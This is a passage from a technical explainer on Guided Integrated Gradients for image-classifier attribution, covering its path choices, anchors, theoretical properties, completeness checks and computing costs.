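$$\int_0^1 |1+3\alpha-6\alpha^2|\,d\alpha + \int_0^1 (3\alpha-3\alpha^2)\,d\alpha \approx 1.00+0.50 = 1.50$$

Moving $x$ first gives a lower objective than either. The slope for $x$ stays at 1 while $y$ is 0, and the slope for $y$ is 0 once $x$ reaches 1. The objective is then 1, the lowest possible value because the output changes by 1.

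The greedy rule misses this path because $y$ has the smaller slope at the start. Moving $y$ adds nothing to the noise objective at first, but it makes the slope for $x$ much steeper later. The greedy path and the best path still give the same attributions, $(1,0)$, while the straight path scores better than the greedy one and assigns half the attribution to the background. A path with a lower noise objective can therefore give less sensible attributions. Finding out whether Guided IG produces better maps for real networks requires testing the maps.

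### How long the path is

Guided IG never moves a pixel away from its final value, so its path has the same L1 length as the straight path. In the example, both paths have length 2.

The Guided IG path is usually longer than the straight path when measured by L2, the ordinary straight-line distance. Going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ by moving $y$ and then $x$ covers a distance of 2, while the diagonal is $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. Kapishnikov and colleagues show that the path can be at most $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as the straight one, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. For an image with 150,528 values, that is about 388 times. The path only gets that long if all the values change by the same amount, one at a time.

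Moving pixels in groups keeps the length far below this limit. If all pixels have equal distances to cover and a fraction $p$ of them moves at any moment, the path is $1/\sqrt{p}$ times as long as the straight one. It is about 3.2 times as long when 10% of the pixels move at once, and twice as long when 25% do. With the same number of steps, each step along the longer path is larger, which makes the sum less accurate unless the slopes change more slowly along that path.

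### Anchors

The path can also stray far from the straight line, through images in which some pixels are complete while others are still at the baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues give two reasons for staying closer. The path is less likely to pass through images very unlike the training data, and the integral over a shorter path takes less computation to approximate. They express this as a penalty on the accumulated distance between the two paths:

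$$\ell_{\text{noise}} + \lambda\int_0^1 \left\|\gamma^F(\alpha)-\gamma^{\text{IG}}(\alpha)\right\| d\alpha$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives back the original objective, while a very large $\lambda$ forces the path onto the straight line. Like the original objective, this combined one can't be minimised exactly, so the method approximates it too. It places $K$ evenly spaced points, called *anchors*, on the straight path and runs Guided IG from the baseline to the first anchor, from there to the second, and so on to the photograph. A pixel's total attribution is the sum of its attributions over the $K+1$ segments. This version is called GIG($K$), so GIG(0) has no anchors. More anchors correspond to a larger $\lambda$ and produce maps closer to IG's.

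With one anchor, the example has to pass through $(0.5, 0.5)$:

- *From $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$*: $y$ has a slope of 0, so it moves first and earns nothing. Then $x$ rises to 0.5 with a slope of $2.5-3x$ and earns 0.875.
- *From $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(1,1)$*: the slopes are 1 for $x$ and 0.75 for $y$, so $y$ again moves first. This time it earns 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Then $x$ finishes with a slope of $4-6x$ and earns −0.25.

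The totals are 0.625 for $x$ and 0.375 for $y$. All of the attribution to the background pixel $y$ comes from the second segment, because at the anchor $y$ has not reached its final value and $x$ is at half brightness, where the slope with respect to $y$ is steepest.

| Path | Attribution of $x$ | Attribution of $y$ | Noise objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (IG) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Guided IG, one anchor | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.67 |
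| Guided IG, no anchors | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |
| $x$ first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an anchor can lie in a region of high gradients, which grows with the number of anchors. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) go further in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, arguing that anchors bring back a basic dependence on the noisy straight path that Guided IG was supposed to avoid.

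Anchors also don't necessarily shorten the path, though they limit how far it strays from the straight line. In the example, the route through $(0.5,0.5)$ is a staircase with four sides of length 0.5, so its L2 length is still 2. This weakens the argument that anchors reduce computation.

The argument about unnatural images has some support. Kim, Lim and colleagues reason that colour values in natural images vary together, as they do along an edge or in a texture, so changing a sparse set of values while holding the rest fixed generally produces an image that could not be a photograph. They also used LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of a neural network, to measure how different the intermediate images looked from the finished photograph. Averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, images in the middle of the Guided IG path were further from the photograph than those of their own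 method, which moves through the compressed representation of a generative model. They acknowledge that LPIPS doesn't directly measure how natural an image is, and a path could well score badly on it simply because it leaves the most influential pixels until last. Every path from the usual black baseline also starts from an unnatural image.

Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default, though the best number depends on the kind of image, as a later section explains. With 20 anchors, 200 steps are divided among 21 segments, or nine or ten steps each. Each step must then cover about a tenth of its segment, which roughly a tenth of the pixels can do by themselves, so most pixels would cross the whole segment in a single jump, using one gradient. If the software counts steps in total rather than per segment, a run with many anchors may therefore need more steps.

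### A corridor instead of anchors

In a footnote, Kapishnikov and colleagues say that there are several ways to limit the distance from the straight path and refer readers to PAIR's library for the latest implementation. *Attribution Methods for Image Classification Models*, a collection of PyTorch code that names PAIR's library as one of its inspirations, has a version of Guided IG that confines every pixel to a corridor around the straight path instead of using anchors.

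At each step, the code computes the fraction $\alpha$ of the straight path that the image would have covered by then. It keeps each pixel's progress within `max_dist` (0.02 by default) of $\alpha$. Any pixel that has covered less than $\alpha-0.02$ of its distance moves up to that point immediately, however large its gradient, and no pixel may go beyond $\alpha+0.02$. Within these limits, the algorithm moves the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients until the image as a whole has covered a fraction $\alpha$ of the total distance. Moves forced by the lower limit also count toward a pixel's attribution.

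This default of 2% is stricter than GIG(20), which divides the path into segments of about 4.8% and so lets a pixel get up to that far ahead of or behind the straight path. A 2% corridor is about as tight as using 49 anchors. In the two-pixel example, it gives nearly the same result as IG. With very small steps, $y$ gets about 0.48 of the credit, compared with 0.5 on the straight path and 0 for Guided IG without limits. We can't tell from two pixels how much a corridor matters for a photograph, but a user who runs the code with its defaults should not expect the maps of GIG(0). Setting `max_dist` to 1 removes the limits.

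The PyTorch version probably follows PAIR's code closely, but a user of either library should look up this parameter and its default before computing a map. The name "Guided IG" doesn't identify the method precisely enough to reproduce a map, so a report should also give the number of anchors or the width of the corridor.

### Choosing the settings

*Logit or probability.* PAIR's library leaves this choice to the user, who writes the function that returns the gradients. The choice affects Guided IG in two ways, because the gradients determine both the order of the pixels and their credit. By the chain rule, the gradient of the class probability is

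$$\nabla S_t = S_t\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_j S_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $S_j$ its probability. The factor $S_t$ in front is the same for every pixel, so it has no effect on which ones move at a given step. It does scale down their credit wherever the probability is low. The order changes because of the sum, which brings in the slopes of all the other classes. A pixel with a large effect on "house finch" can have a small slope for the probability if it affects similar birds just as much, and it will then move early.

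Published work differs on whether to explain the logit or the probability. Kim, Lim and colleagues explain the probability. The PyTorch code uses the logit for Guided IG but the probability for Blur IG, a related method whose path goes from a blurred photograph to a sharp one. If the two methods are compared using this code, differences between their maps could therefore come from either the path or the choice of output.

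Kapishnikov and colleagues used 200 steps, and so did Kim and colleagues when they compared Guided IG with Spectral IG in 2026. The PyTorch default is 128. Each image depends on the previous gradient, so the steps have to run one after another, which affects the running time.

Checking the sum of the attributions works as it does for IG, but doubling the number of steps and comparing the maps pixel by pixel is harder to interpret. With Guided IG, more steps also change the path, because the method computes gradients at different images and so selects different pixels. Two maps can therefore differ at individual pixels even though both have accurate totals. If their bright areas are in different places, the map is too unstable to rely on.

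*The fraction.* In the exact definition of Guided IG, only the pixel with the smallest slope moves at any moment, along with any tied with it. Moving 150,528 values one by one would take far too long, so in practice a fraction of them move together at each step. According to Kapishnikov and colleagues, more steps and a smaller fraction bring the result closer to the exact one. They used 10%, while the PyTorch default is 25%.

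At the other extreme, a fraction of 100% selects every unfinished pixel. Every pixel then covers the same share of its remaining distance at each step, so the image stays on the straight path and the algorithm becomes IG, with each gradient taken at the start of its step. A second way to test an implementation is therefore to check that its map at 100% matches the map from an IG program that uses the same baseline, output and sum.

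There is little evidence on how much the fraction matters in between. Kim, Lim and colleagues tried 5%, 10% and 20%, and a faithfulness score hardly changed, though 5% was often the best. But they tested their own method, which applies the fraction to the dimensions of a generative model's representation, not to pixels.

Implementations also differ in which pixels they take the fraction of. The text of the 2021 paper uses 10% of the unfinished pixels, so the selected group shrinks as the image fills in. The PyTorch code uses a fraction of all pixels, including finished ones, so the group stays the same size. Once fewer unfinished pixels remain than the group size, they all move together in proportion to their remaining distance. With a fraction of 25% and a wide corridor, the last quarter of the pixels, including many with the steepest slopes, would no longer be guided.

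*The baseline.* Kapishnikov and colleagues used a black baseline for their main comparisons. An image made of zeros is only black if the pixel values haven't been normalised. Many PyTorch models take inputs from which the average colour of the training images has been subtracted, so zero is a medium tone. In the PyTorch collection, Guided IG uses zeros by default, while IG uses the lowest value in the image, which is close to black. Anyone comparing the two methods needs to set the same baseline for both.

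The PyTorch code accepts several images at once, but its Guided IG function adds up distances and ranks gradients over the whole batch. An image with small gradients would then move before the others, and its map would depend on which other images were in the batch. Running each image separately avoids this.

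## Checking what the attributions guarantee and where they mislead

Guided IG chooses its path as it runs, so proofs about IG, which assume a path fixed in advance, don't automatically apply to it. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and symmetry still hold. They leave additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of models, for further study. Additivity fails, and the counterexample also shows how a Guided IG map can mislead.

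### Completeness

As the image moves along a path, the output changes at a rate equal to slope times speed, summed over all pixels:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i g_i(\alpha)\,v_i(\alpha)$$

Integrating the left side gives $F(x)-F(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. This holds for any path between the two images, with or without anchors.

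This guarantee requires the function to have a gradient along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere would do. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample, since it is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1 with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Their corrected version requires that the output change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and that the function have a gradient at almost every point of the path itself. In their example, $\max(x,y)$ fails the second condition on the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, because the whole path lies on the line $x=y$, where the function has a crease and therefore no gradient.

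IG has this problem only if its straight path lies on a crease, but Guided IG can steer towards one. In $\max(x,y)$, the smaller variable has a slope of 0 and the larger a slope of 1. The greedy rule therefore moves the smaller variable until it overtakes the other, then switches. Every move uses a slope of 0, so it adds nothing to the attributions, even though the output rises at each overtaking. If the software gives the whole gradient to one of two tied inputs, as max-pooling does, Guided IG returns $(0,0)$ for an output that rose by 1. This happens with any even number of steps when one pixel moves at a time. This example doesn't show how much credit is lost this way in a real network, but comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output will.

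### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Kapishnikov and colleagues use completeness to derive the first part of sensitivity, which covers the case where the input and baseline differ in only one pixel and the output changes. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, add that the derivation needs a monotone path, on which no pixel reverses direction. Otherwise, a pixel with the same value at both ends could move away, come back and receive credit. Guided IG never moves a pixel that already has its final value, so the derivation holds. When only one pixel can move, Guided IG gives the same result as IG.

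The second part holds because the function's slope with respect to a pixel it ignores is zero everywhere, so changing that pixel along the path adds nothing to its attribution. But a pixel with an attribution of zero can still affect the model's output.

Guided IG satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the gradients of the output with respect to the pixels. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients at every image, so Guided IG changes the pixels in the same order and gives them the same attributions in both. The results can still differ because of rounding, or because of how the software sets the gradient at points where the function isn't differentiable.

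### Symmetry, and the claim that IG is unique

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove symmetry by following two interchangeable features that match in the baseline and in the input. In outline:

1. While the two features have equal values, they have equal slopes, because nudging either one has the same effect on the output.
2. With equal slopes, they are either both among the smallest or both not, so they move together or stay still together.
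3. They start out equal and therefore remain equal. Equal slopes times equal speeds give equal credit.

The proof relies on exact ties, which the 2021 pseudocode preserves by selecting every pixel at or below a threshold. For the function $xy$, a program that instead selects a fixed number of pixels and breaks ties by position would move $x$ first and return $(0,1)$, where symmetry requires $(0.5,0.5)$. Rounding errors can have a similar effect. Once $x$ is slightly ahead of $y$, it has the smaller slope, so the rule moves it again and the gap grows.

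Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Guided IG does not contradict this, because their claim concerns methods whose path depends on the baseline and input but not on the model. If two interchangeable features take different values along such a path, there is a function for which the path gives them unequal credit. Lerma and Lucas follow the original proof in constructing this function, which is essentially the product of the two features over the stretch where they differ. The construction doesn't work against Guided IG, whose path changes with the function.

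The original claim fails because of the bending paths mentioned in the first section. Lerma and Lucas construct one in which the size of the bend is proportional to $(p_1-p_2)^2+(q_1-q_2)^2$, where $p$ is the baseline and $q$ the input. The bend vanishes when the two features are equal in both the baseline and the input. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,0.5)$, the path passes through $(0.4375, 0.1875)$, while the straight line has $y\approx 0.219$ at the same $x$. Lerma and Lucas call the example artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

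The repaired theorem of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also requires that a change of units leave the attributions unchanged, and Guided IG fails this condition. In the $xy$ example, measuring $x$ on a scale from 0 to 100 changes the function to $xy/100$ and the input to $(100,1)$. After the first step, the slope for $x$ is a hundredth of the slope for $y$, so $x$ moves first and the attributions change from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0,1)$. Converting a whole image from a 0–255 scale to 0–1 is harmless because every slope grows by the same factor, but dividing the red, green and blue values by different numbers can change the order in which they move.

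### Linearity fails

IG is linear because it evaluates every model at the same intermediate images, where the slopes of a sum are the sums of the slopes. Guided IG gives each model its own path. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the attributions of $(x, y)$ are:

| Function | IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $0.01x$ | (0.01, 0) | (0.01, 0) |
| Sum of the two rows above | (0.51, 0.5) | (0.51, 0.5) |
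| $xy + 0.01x$ | (0.51, 0.5) | **(1.01, 0)** |

For $xy$ alone, the two slopes are equal throughout, so the variables move together. Adding $0.01x$ gives $x$ a slope of 0.01 at the baseline, while $y$ still has a slope of 0, so Guided IG moves $y$ first. The slope of $y$ stays at 0 while $x$ is 0, so $y$ reaches 1 with zero attribution. Then $x$ moves with a slope of 1.01 and receives all the attribution.

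Lerma and Lucas interpret the attributions for $xy$ geometrically. On a path across the unit square, the attribution of $x$ is the area under the path and the attribution of $y$ is the area above it. The diagonal cuts the square in half, so $x$ and $y$ get equal attributions. The added term makes Guided IG go up the left edge and then along the top, so the whole square lies under the path and $x$ gets all of the attribution for $xy$.

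Guided IG's failure to satisfy linearity can't be repaired without giving up adaptive paths or another property. Lundstrom and colleagues define *non-decreasing positivity* to mean that no attribution is negative if the output never falls as pixels move towards their input values. For smooth functions, they prove that only averages over monotone paths chosen independently of the model can combine this property with completeness, linearity and the second part of sensitivity. Guided IG has all of these properties except linearity. No such average can reproduce its results, because the average would have to put all its weight on paths that move $y$ first to match Guided IG on $xy + 0.01x$, and all its weight on paths that move $x$ first to match it on $xy + 0.01y$.

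Multiplying a model by a constant multiplies its Guided IG map by the same constant, as linearity requires, because all slopes change by the same factor and their order stays the same. But linearity does not generally hold when models are combined, so the map for the average of two classifiers is generally not the average of their maps. To explain why a network preferred "house finch" to a similar bird, it is therefore better to run Guided IG on the difference between the two logits than to subtract one map from the other.

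### A needed pixel can get nothing

Guided IG's attribution of 0 for $y$ in $xy+0.01x$ is badly misleading, because changing $y$ from 1 to 0 while $x$ stays at 1 cuts the output from 1.01 to 0.01. The function behaves like a detector that responds strongly only when two features, such as a beak and a wing, are present together, but Guided IG attributes the output to only one of them.

The earlier example $x+3x(1-x)y$ produced almost the same attributions, $(1,0)$, but there $y$ really has no effect on the finished image. Guided IG without anchors can't distinguish the two cases, and adding anchors doesn't help:

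| Method | Attribution of $y$ in $x+3x(1-x)y$, where it has no effect at the end | Attribution of $y$ in $xy+0.01x$, where it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0 | 0 |
| Guided IG, 1 anchor | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.487 | 0.476 |
| IG | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In $xy+0.01x$, $K$ anchors give $y$ a credit of $K/(2K+2)$, because $x$ is already above 0 at every anchor after the baseline, so the function has a nonzero slope in $y$. With 20 anchors, $y$ recovers nearly all the credit IG gives it, which Guided IG had wrongly removed. But in the other function, the pixel with no effect recovers slightly more, so anchors also restore credit that Guided IG was right to remove.

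Running Guided IG backwards, from the photograph to the baseline, separates these two functions. IG would return the same numbers with the opposite sign. Guided IG gives the irrelevant $y$ zero again, but gives the needed $y$ about −0.51, because both pixels are now lit when the path starts. But on a function where either of two pixels would be enough on its own, the backward run can wrongly give all the credit to one of them. Changing the suspect pixels in the photograph and measuring the output is still the more direct test.

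### Small changes can move half the credit

The term $0.01x$ changes the output by at most 0.01 anywhere between the baseline and the input, but it moves half the credit from $y$ to $x$. In the exact version of Guided IG, a term of $0.000001x$ would do the same. Two networks with nearly identical predictions, such as one network before and after a little extra training, could therefore have very different maps. With 20 anchors, the added term only lowers the attribution to $y$ from 0.5 to 0.476.

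A slight change to the image can have the same effect. For $xy$ with the input $(1, 1.01)$, Guided IG with very small steps gives $(1.01, 0)$, and with the input $(1, 0.99)$ it gives $(0, 0.99)$. Changing the second pixel's brightness by 2% moves all the credit from the first pixel to the second. IG splits the credit evenly in both cases. Lundstrom and colleagues prove a limit on how fast IG attributions can change with the input when the model's gradient varies smoothly. For $xy$, the limit is about 1.5 times the change in the input, or 0.03 here. They also show that this limit can fail in networks with ReLU or max functions.

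In a photograph, thousands of colour values move at each step, so jumps this large may be rare. A user can look for them, as with IG, by adding faint noise to the image and recomputing the map. If a bright region of the map goes dark while the class score stays the same, the region's attribution depended on a near tie in the pixel order.

### How to check completeness

The check needs two extra evaluations of the model:

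1. Compute $F(x)-F(x')$ using the same output as the gradients. If the gradients belong to the class probability, a difference in logits won't match.
2. Add up the signed attributions over all positions and all three colours. This has to happen before the software takes absolute values, clips bright pixels or smooths the map.
3. Compare the two numbers. If $F(x)-F(x')$ is close to zero, look at the absolute gap, since a percentage would exaggerate it.
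4. If the gap is too large, double the number of steps and repeat.

For $x+3x(1-x)y$ with no anchors and one pixel moving at a time, the attributions should sum to 1. They sum to 4 with 2 steps, 1.3 with 20 and 1.03 with 200. The error with $T$ steps is $6/T$, as found earlier, so it falls to 5% at 120 steps.

A gap that doesn't shrink points to another cause, usually gradients for the wrong class or output, a baseline that differs from the one in the code, or absolute values taken too early. If none of these applies, the path may be running along a crease, as with $\max(x,y)$. One can test this by replacing ReLU and max operations with smooth versions only when computing the map, with steps that are short compared with the width of the smoothing.

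With anchors, the check also works on each segment of the path. The attributions from one anchor to the next should sum to the difference in output between those two images, so a mismatch shows which segment the error arises in.

Passing the completeness check is not evidence that the credit went to the right pixels. For $xy+0.01x$, the attributions sum to exactly 1.01 with only two steps, although the attribution of $y$ is misleading. For $x+3x(1-x)y$, the attributions are more sensible, but their sum is still 3% off after 200 steps. Sarpong and Commey call completeness a trivial test for methods that satisfy it by construction.

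### The 2026 taxonomy and checklist

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy compares the properties of many attribution methods. Its entry for Guided IG disagrees with the 2021 paper and with the examples above:

| Property | Kapishnikov and colleagues | Sarpong and Commey | Result of the arguments above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds | Holds | Holds unless the path follows a crease |
| Sensitivity, both parts | Holds | Holds | First part needs completeness; second holds |
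| Implementation invariance | Holds | Conditional | Holds |
| Symmetry | Holds | Fails | Holds if the software keeps exact ties |
| Linearity | Additivity left open | Holds | Fails |
| Continuity in the input | Not discussed | Holds | Fails |

The taxonomy describes Guided IG as following the steepest slopes, but the published algorithm does the reverse. It says Guided IG lacks symmetry, on the grounds that a path that depends on gradients stops treating pixels alike when they are swapped. But swapping the pixels in both the image and the model swaps their gradients too. It treats implementation invariance as conditional because rewriting a network might change the gradients, but gradients with respect to the pixels depend only on the function the network computes. It gives no specific argument that Guided IG is linear or continuous.

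Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist is more useful here. They offer it as a proposal, not as a standard that the field has agreed on. For a Guided IG map, it amounts to stating:

- the model, the image, the class, and whether the map explains the logit or the probability
- whether the features are single colour values or whole pixels, and how the software merged, clipped and coloured them
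- the baseline
- the number of steps, the fraction, and the number of anchors or the width of the corridor
- which properties hold, and the gap found in the completeness check
- whether the map changes when random weights replace the trained ones
- one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
- the known ways in which the method can fail on this kind of data

The random-weights test can expose a map that has little to do with what the network learned, but a map that passes can still be wrong. Sarpong and Commey also warn against treating a map's agreement with human annotations as faithfulness to the model, since a model may rely on the background, as in the goldfinch example. A report on Guided IG should list among its known failures that dark areas may contain pixels the prediction depends on.

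## Estimating the computing cost

Guided IG and IG both compute one gradient per step, so a 200-step map takes 200 gradients with either method. But when Zhuo and Ge (2024) timed both in *IG²*, Guided IG took 4.5 to 17 times as long as IG, depending on the data. Most of the difference arises because IG can make better use of a graphics processor (GPU).

### One image at a time

A GPU processes a batch of images much faster than the same images one at a time. IG's intermediate images are dimmed copies of the photograph, so software can prepare them all in advance and send them through the network in large batches. Guided IG can't prepare its second image until it has the gradient for the first. With 200 steps, it sends 200 images through the network one at a time, leaving much of the GPU idle.

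Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that different photographs can still share a batch. The software computes the first step for all of them together, then the second, and so on. It has to rank each photograph's gradients separately, which the PyTorch code described earlier does not do.

The computation for a single photograph can run in parallel only if it uses anchors, although Kapishnikov and colleagues say it can't run in parallel. Every anchor lies on the straight path, so the start and end of each segment are known in advance. With 20 anchors, the 21 segments can run as a batch of 21 images, and 210 steps take ten rounds. The corridor version doesn't allow this, because each of its images depends on the one before.

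### Ranking and the inner loop

After each gradient, Guided IG also has to rank the pixels and move the selected ones. Sorting 150,528 values takes about 2.6 million comparisons, while a gradient through a typical image network takes billions of arithmetic operations. The ranking still takes longer than one would expect from these counts, because it consists of many small operations, each with its own start-up delay on a GPU. If the software ranks on the main processor instead, it has to copy the gradient off the GPU and the new image back at every step.

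The inner loop, which selects more pixels when the first group cannot move far enough to complete a step, adds rankings but no gradients. Each repeat finishes at least a tenth of the unfinished pixels, so about 100 repeats would finish an image of 150,528 values. Without anchors, the loop therefore adds at most about 100 rankings to a run, whatever the number of steps. With 20 anchors, this limit applies to each of the 21 segments, so the loop can add up to about 2,100 rankings. Anchors can therefore slow a run even if the number of gradients stays the same, unless the segments run in parallel.

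For one photograph, the ratio of the two running times is roughly

$$\frac{\text{time for Guided IG}}{\text{time for IG}} \approx \frac{g+r}{b}$$

where $g$ is the time for a gradient computed on its own, $r$ is the time for ranking and moving pixels at each step, and $b$ is the time per gradient in a batch. Without batching, $b$ equals $g$, and only the ranking makes Guided IG slower.

### Timings from 2024

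Zhuo and Ge ran all methods on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017. They used the same number of steps for every method, and the same batch size for those that allow batches. Besides ImageNet, they tested TREC, a set of short questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for, and wafer maps, which are small images of defects on silicon wafers. These are their average times in seconds per explanation:

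| Method | ImageNet | TREC | Wafer maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 0.13 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| IG | 8.14 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Expected IG | 8.34 | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| Guided IG | 37.0 | 4.48 | 6.39 |
| IG² | 108.2 | 9.80 | 18.3 |
| DeepSHAP | 111.0 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 3,150.2 | 1.8 | 75.0 |

Guided IG took about 4.5 times as long as IG on ImageNet, 17 times as long on TREC and 7 times as long on wafer maps. A larger ratio on TREC makes sense because a small computation leaves more of the GPU idle when it runs alone, so IG gains more from batching.

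The TREC times also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap is due to ranking. Zhuo and Ge list 1,000 steps for their own method on TREC. If the other methods also used 1,000, Guided IG took 4.5 milliseconds per step, about 3 of them for the gradient. IG took 0.26 milliseconds per gradient. Batching would then account for a factor of about 11.5, and ranking and other overheads for a factor of 1.5. The same calculation doesn't work for ImageNet, where the listed 500 steps at 0.13 seconds per gradient would take 65 seconds, longer than the whole Guided IG run. The time for a single gradient there probably includes a fixed start-up time, unless the runs used fewer steps.

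IG², which builds its path by comparing the photograph with images of other classes, shows how much time batching can save. Zhuo and Ge estimate that it needs about 20 times as many gradients as other path methods, because it usually compares the photograph with about ten others and computes two gradients per step for each. But on ImageNet it took less than three times as long as Guided IG, since the ten comparisons can share a batch. Running ten photographs together should speed up Guided IG similarly. Zhuo and Ge say IG² takes 10 to 20 times as long as IG, although their figures for TREC give a factor of 38.

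The running times of the other competing methods vary more with the data. Expected IG, which draws its baselines from the training images, took about as long as IG on ImageNet. KernelSHAP, which repeatedly hides parts of the input, took over 52 minutes per photograph, even after Zhuo and Ge reduced each photograph to a 13-by-13 grid of patches.

### Timings from 2026

Kim and colleagues timed several methods with 200 steps on ImageNet photographs, running the network ResNet18 on Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. IG took 1.05 seconds per photograph and their own Spectral IG took 1.21. SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates attribution on few pixels, took about 12 seconds.

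They plot the time for Guided IG but don't state it in the text. They describe SAMP as nearly six times slower than methods such as Guided IG and Spectral IG, which would put Guided IG at about 2 seconds, roughly twice as long as IG. This estimate is rough because the description doesn't fit Spectral IG, which was about ten times faster than SAMP.

The gap is smaller than in 2024 mainly because IG did not process its intermediate images in batches, as it usually does. Kim and colleagues used a batch size of 1, which they say avoids a loss of precision, and their published code processes the images one by one to save memory. Both methods therefore computed 200 gradients in sequence. IG took about 5 milliseconds per step. If the estimate of 2 seconds is right, Guided IG took about 10 milliseconds per step, with the extra 5 spent ranking and moving pixels. The gap would widen again if IG ran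 in batches on the same hardware.

Spectral IG would also benefit from batching, since its path depends only on the photograph and the baseline. Its overhead is less certain. Kim and colleagues report that it takes 16% longer than IG, or 0.16 seconds more. But in a separate test on five photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, constructing the path alone took 0.41 seconds. Their running-time formula includes this construction once per photograph, but their code rebuilds an image from its components at every step.

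SAMP is slow because it took an average of 2,040 steps. Each step took about 6 milliseconds, only slightly longer than a step of IG.

*Manifold-Aligned Guided IG*, the variant by Kim, Lim and colleagues that moves through a generative model's compressed representation, needs more computation than Guided IG for the same number of steps. For 200 steps, its pseudocode computes 199 gradients through both the classifier and the generative model to build the path, then 200 more through the classifier to get the attributions. The second set can run in batches because the path is already complete. Software could also avoid computing nearly all of the second set by storing the classifier's gradients from the first, since both sets use almost all the same images.

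The extra computation makes the sum more accurate. Kim, Lim and colleagues found that, at 200 steps, their method's error in the completeness check was about 10% smaller than Guided IG's on ImageNet and about a third smaller on photographs of pets and flowers. If Guided IG's error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, as it was in the two-pixel example, it would need between 11% and 50% more steps to match their method's error. Those steps may well take less computation than running a generative model.

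### The disagreement over complexity

Kapishnikov and colleagues state that Guided IG has the same asymptotic time complexity as IG, meaning that its running time grows at the same rate as IG's as the number of steps or pixels increases. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions*. They give IG's complexity as $O(m)$, where $m$ is the number of gradient computations along a path, and Guided IG's as $O(mn)$, because they say it needs $n$ separate paths.

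The published algorithm supports Kapishnikov and colleagues, because it follows one path and computes one gradient at each step. Anchors divide this path into segments but don't add paths. The ranking doesn't change the order of growth either, because finding the smallest 10% of $N$ values can take time proportional to $N$, and any gradient computation has to produce $N$ numbers anyway. Li and colleagues group Guided IG with Expected Gradients (also called Expected IG), which does average over several paths.

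Their settings also contradict the claim, since they list $n=1$ for Guided IG. They gave it only 20 gradients, compared with 100 for IG and the 200 that Kapishnikov and colleagues used. With so few steps, Guided IG is fast but inaccurate, as the two-pixel example showed. The least computationally demanding version of their method, NeFLAG, samples a point close to the photograph instead of following a path from a baseline, and needed fewer than two steps on average to find that point.

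Kim, Lim and colleagues instead claim that Guided IG typically needs on the order of $1/q$ steps, where $q$ is the fraction of pixels selected. That would mean about ten steps for a fraction of 10%, but the number of steps and the fraction are set independently, and they used 200 steps.

The claim of equal complexity depends on moving pixels in groups. The exact version would need at least one gradient for each of the 150,528 values, so a single map would take about 25 minutes at 10 milliseconds per step.

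### A budget for 50,000 images

The standard ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs. On a single GPU, explaining all of them would take about this long:

| Task | IG, 2024 | Guided IG, 2024 | IG, 2026 | Guided IG, 2026 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One map | 8.14 s | 37 s | 1.05 s | 2 s |
| 50,000 maps | 4.7 days | 21 days | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| One map averaged over 25 noisy copies | 3.4 minutes | 15 minutes | 26 s | 50 s |
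| 50,000 averaged maps | 118 days | 535 days | 15 days | 29 days |

Hardware explains only part of the difference between the 2024 and 2026 columns, because the networks differed and the numbers of steps may have too. The photographs can be processed independently, so eight GPUs would cut the 21 days to less than three.

The last two rows are for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many noisy copies of a photograph. Their times are calculated as if each copy took as long as a separate photograph. This overestimates the time for Guided IG, because the 25 copies can share a batch. If batching made its gradients as fast as IG's on the 2024 hardware, an averaged map would take about 3.4 minutes plus the time for ranking, instead of 15 minutes. IG would gain less because it already uses batches for a single photograph. Averaging therefore narrows the gap between the two methods, provided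 the GPU has enough memory.

Few studies of map quality need all 50,000 photographs. Kim, Lim and colleagues used 500 ImageNet photographs for their main comparison and 5,000 for a larger check. At the 2024 speed, Guided IG would take about 5 hours to process the 500 photographs and about 2 days to process the 5,000.

The checks recommended earlier require more computation. Doubling the number of steps from 200 to 400 requires 200 new gradients for IG, because the original images are also on the finer path. Guided IG needs 400 new gradients because its path changes. Averaging over a black and a white baseline doubles the number of gradients for both methods, but Guided IG can run the two baselines in parallel.

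Timing Guided IG on a few photographs with the intended settings gives a better estimate than published timings, which are a poor guide to a different network or GPU. The estimate is the average time per photograph, excluding the first run because it includes start-up time, multiplied by the number of photographs. Repeating the test with batches of 8, 16 and 32 photographs shows how much time batching saves and which batch sizes exceed the GPU's memory.

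## Measuring whether the maps are better on natural images

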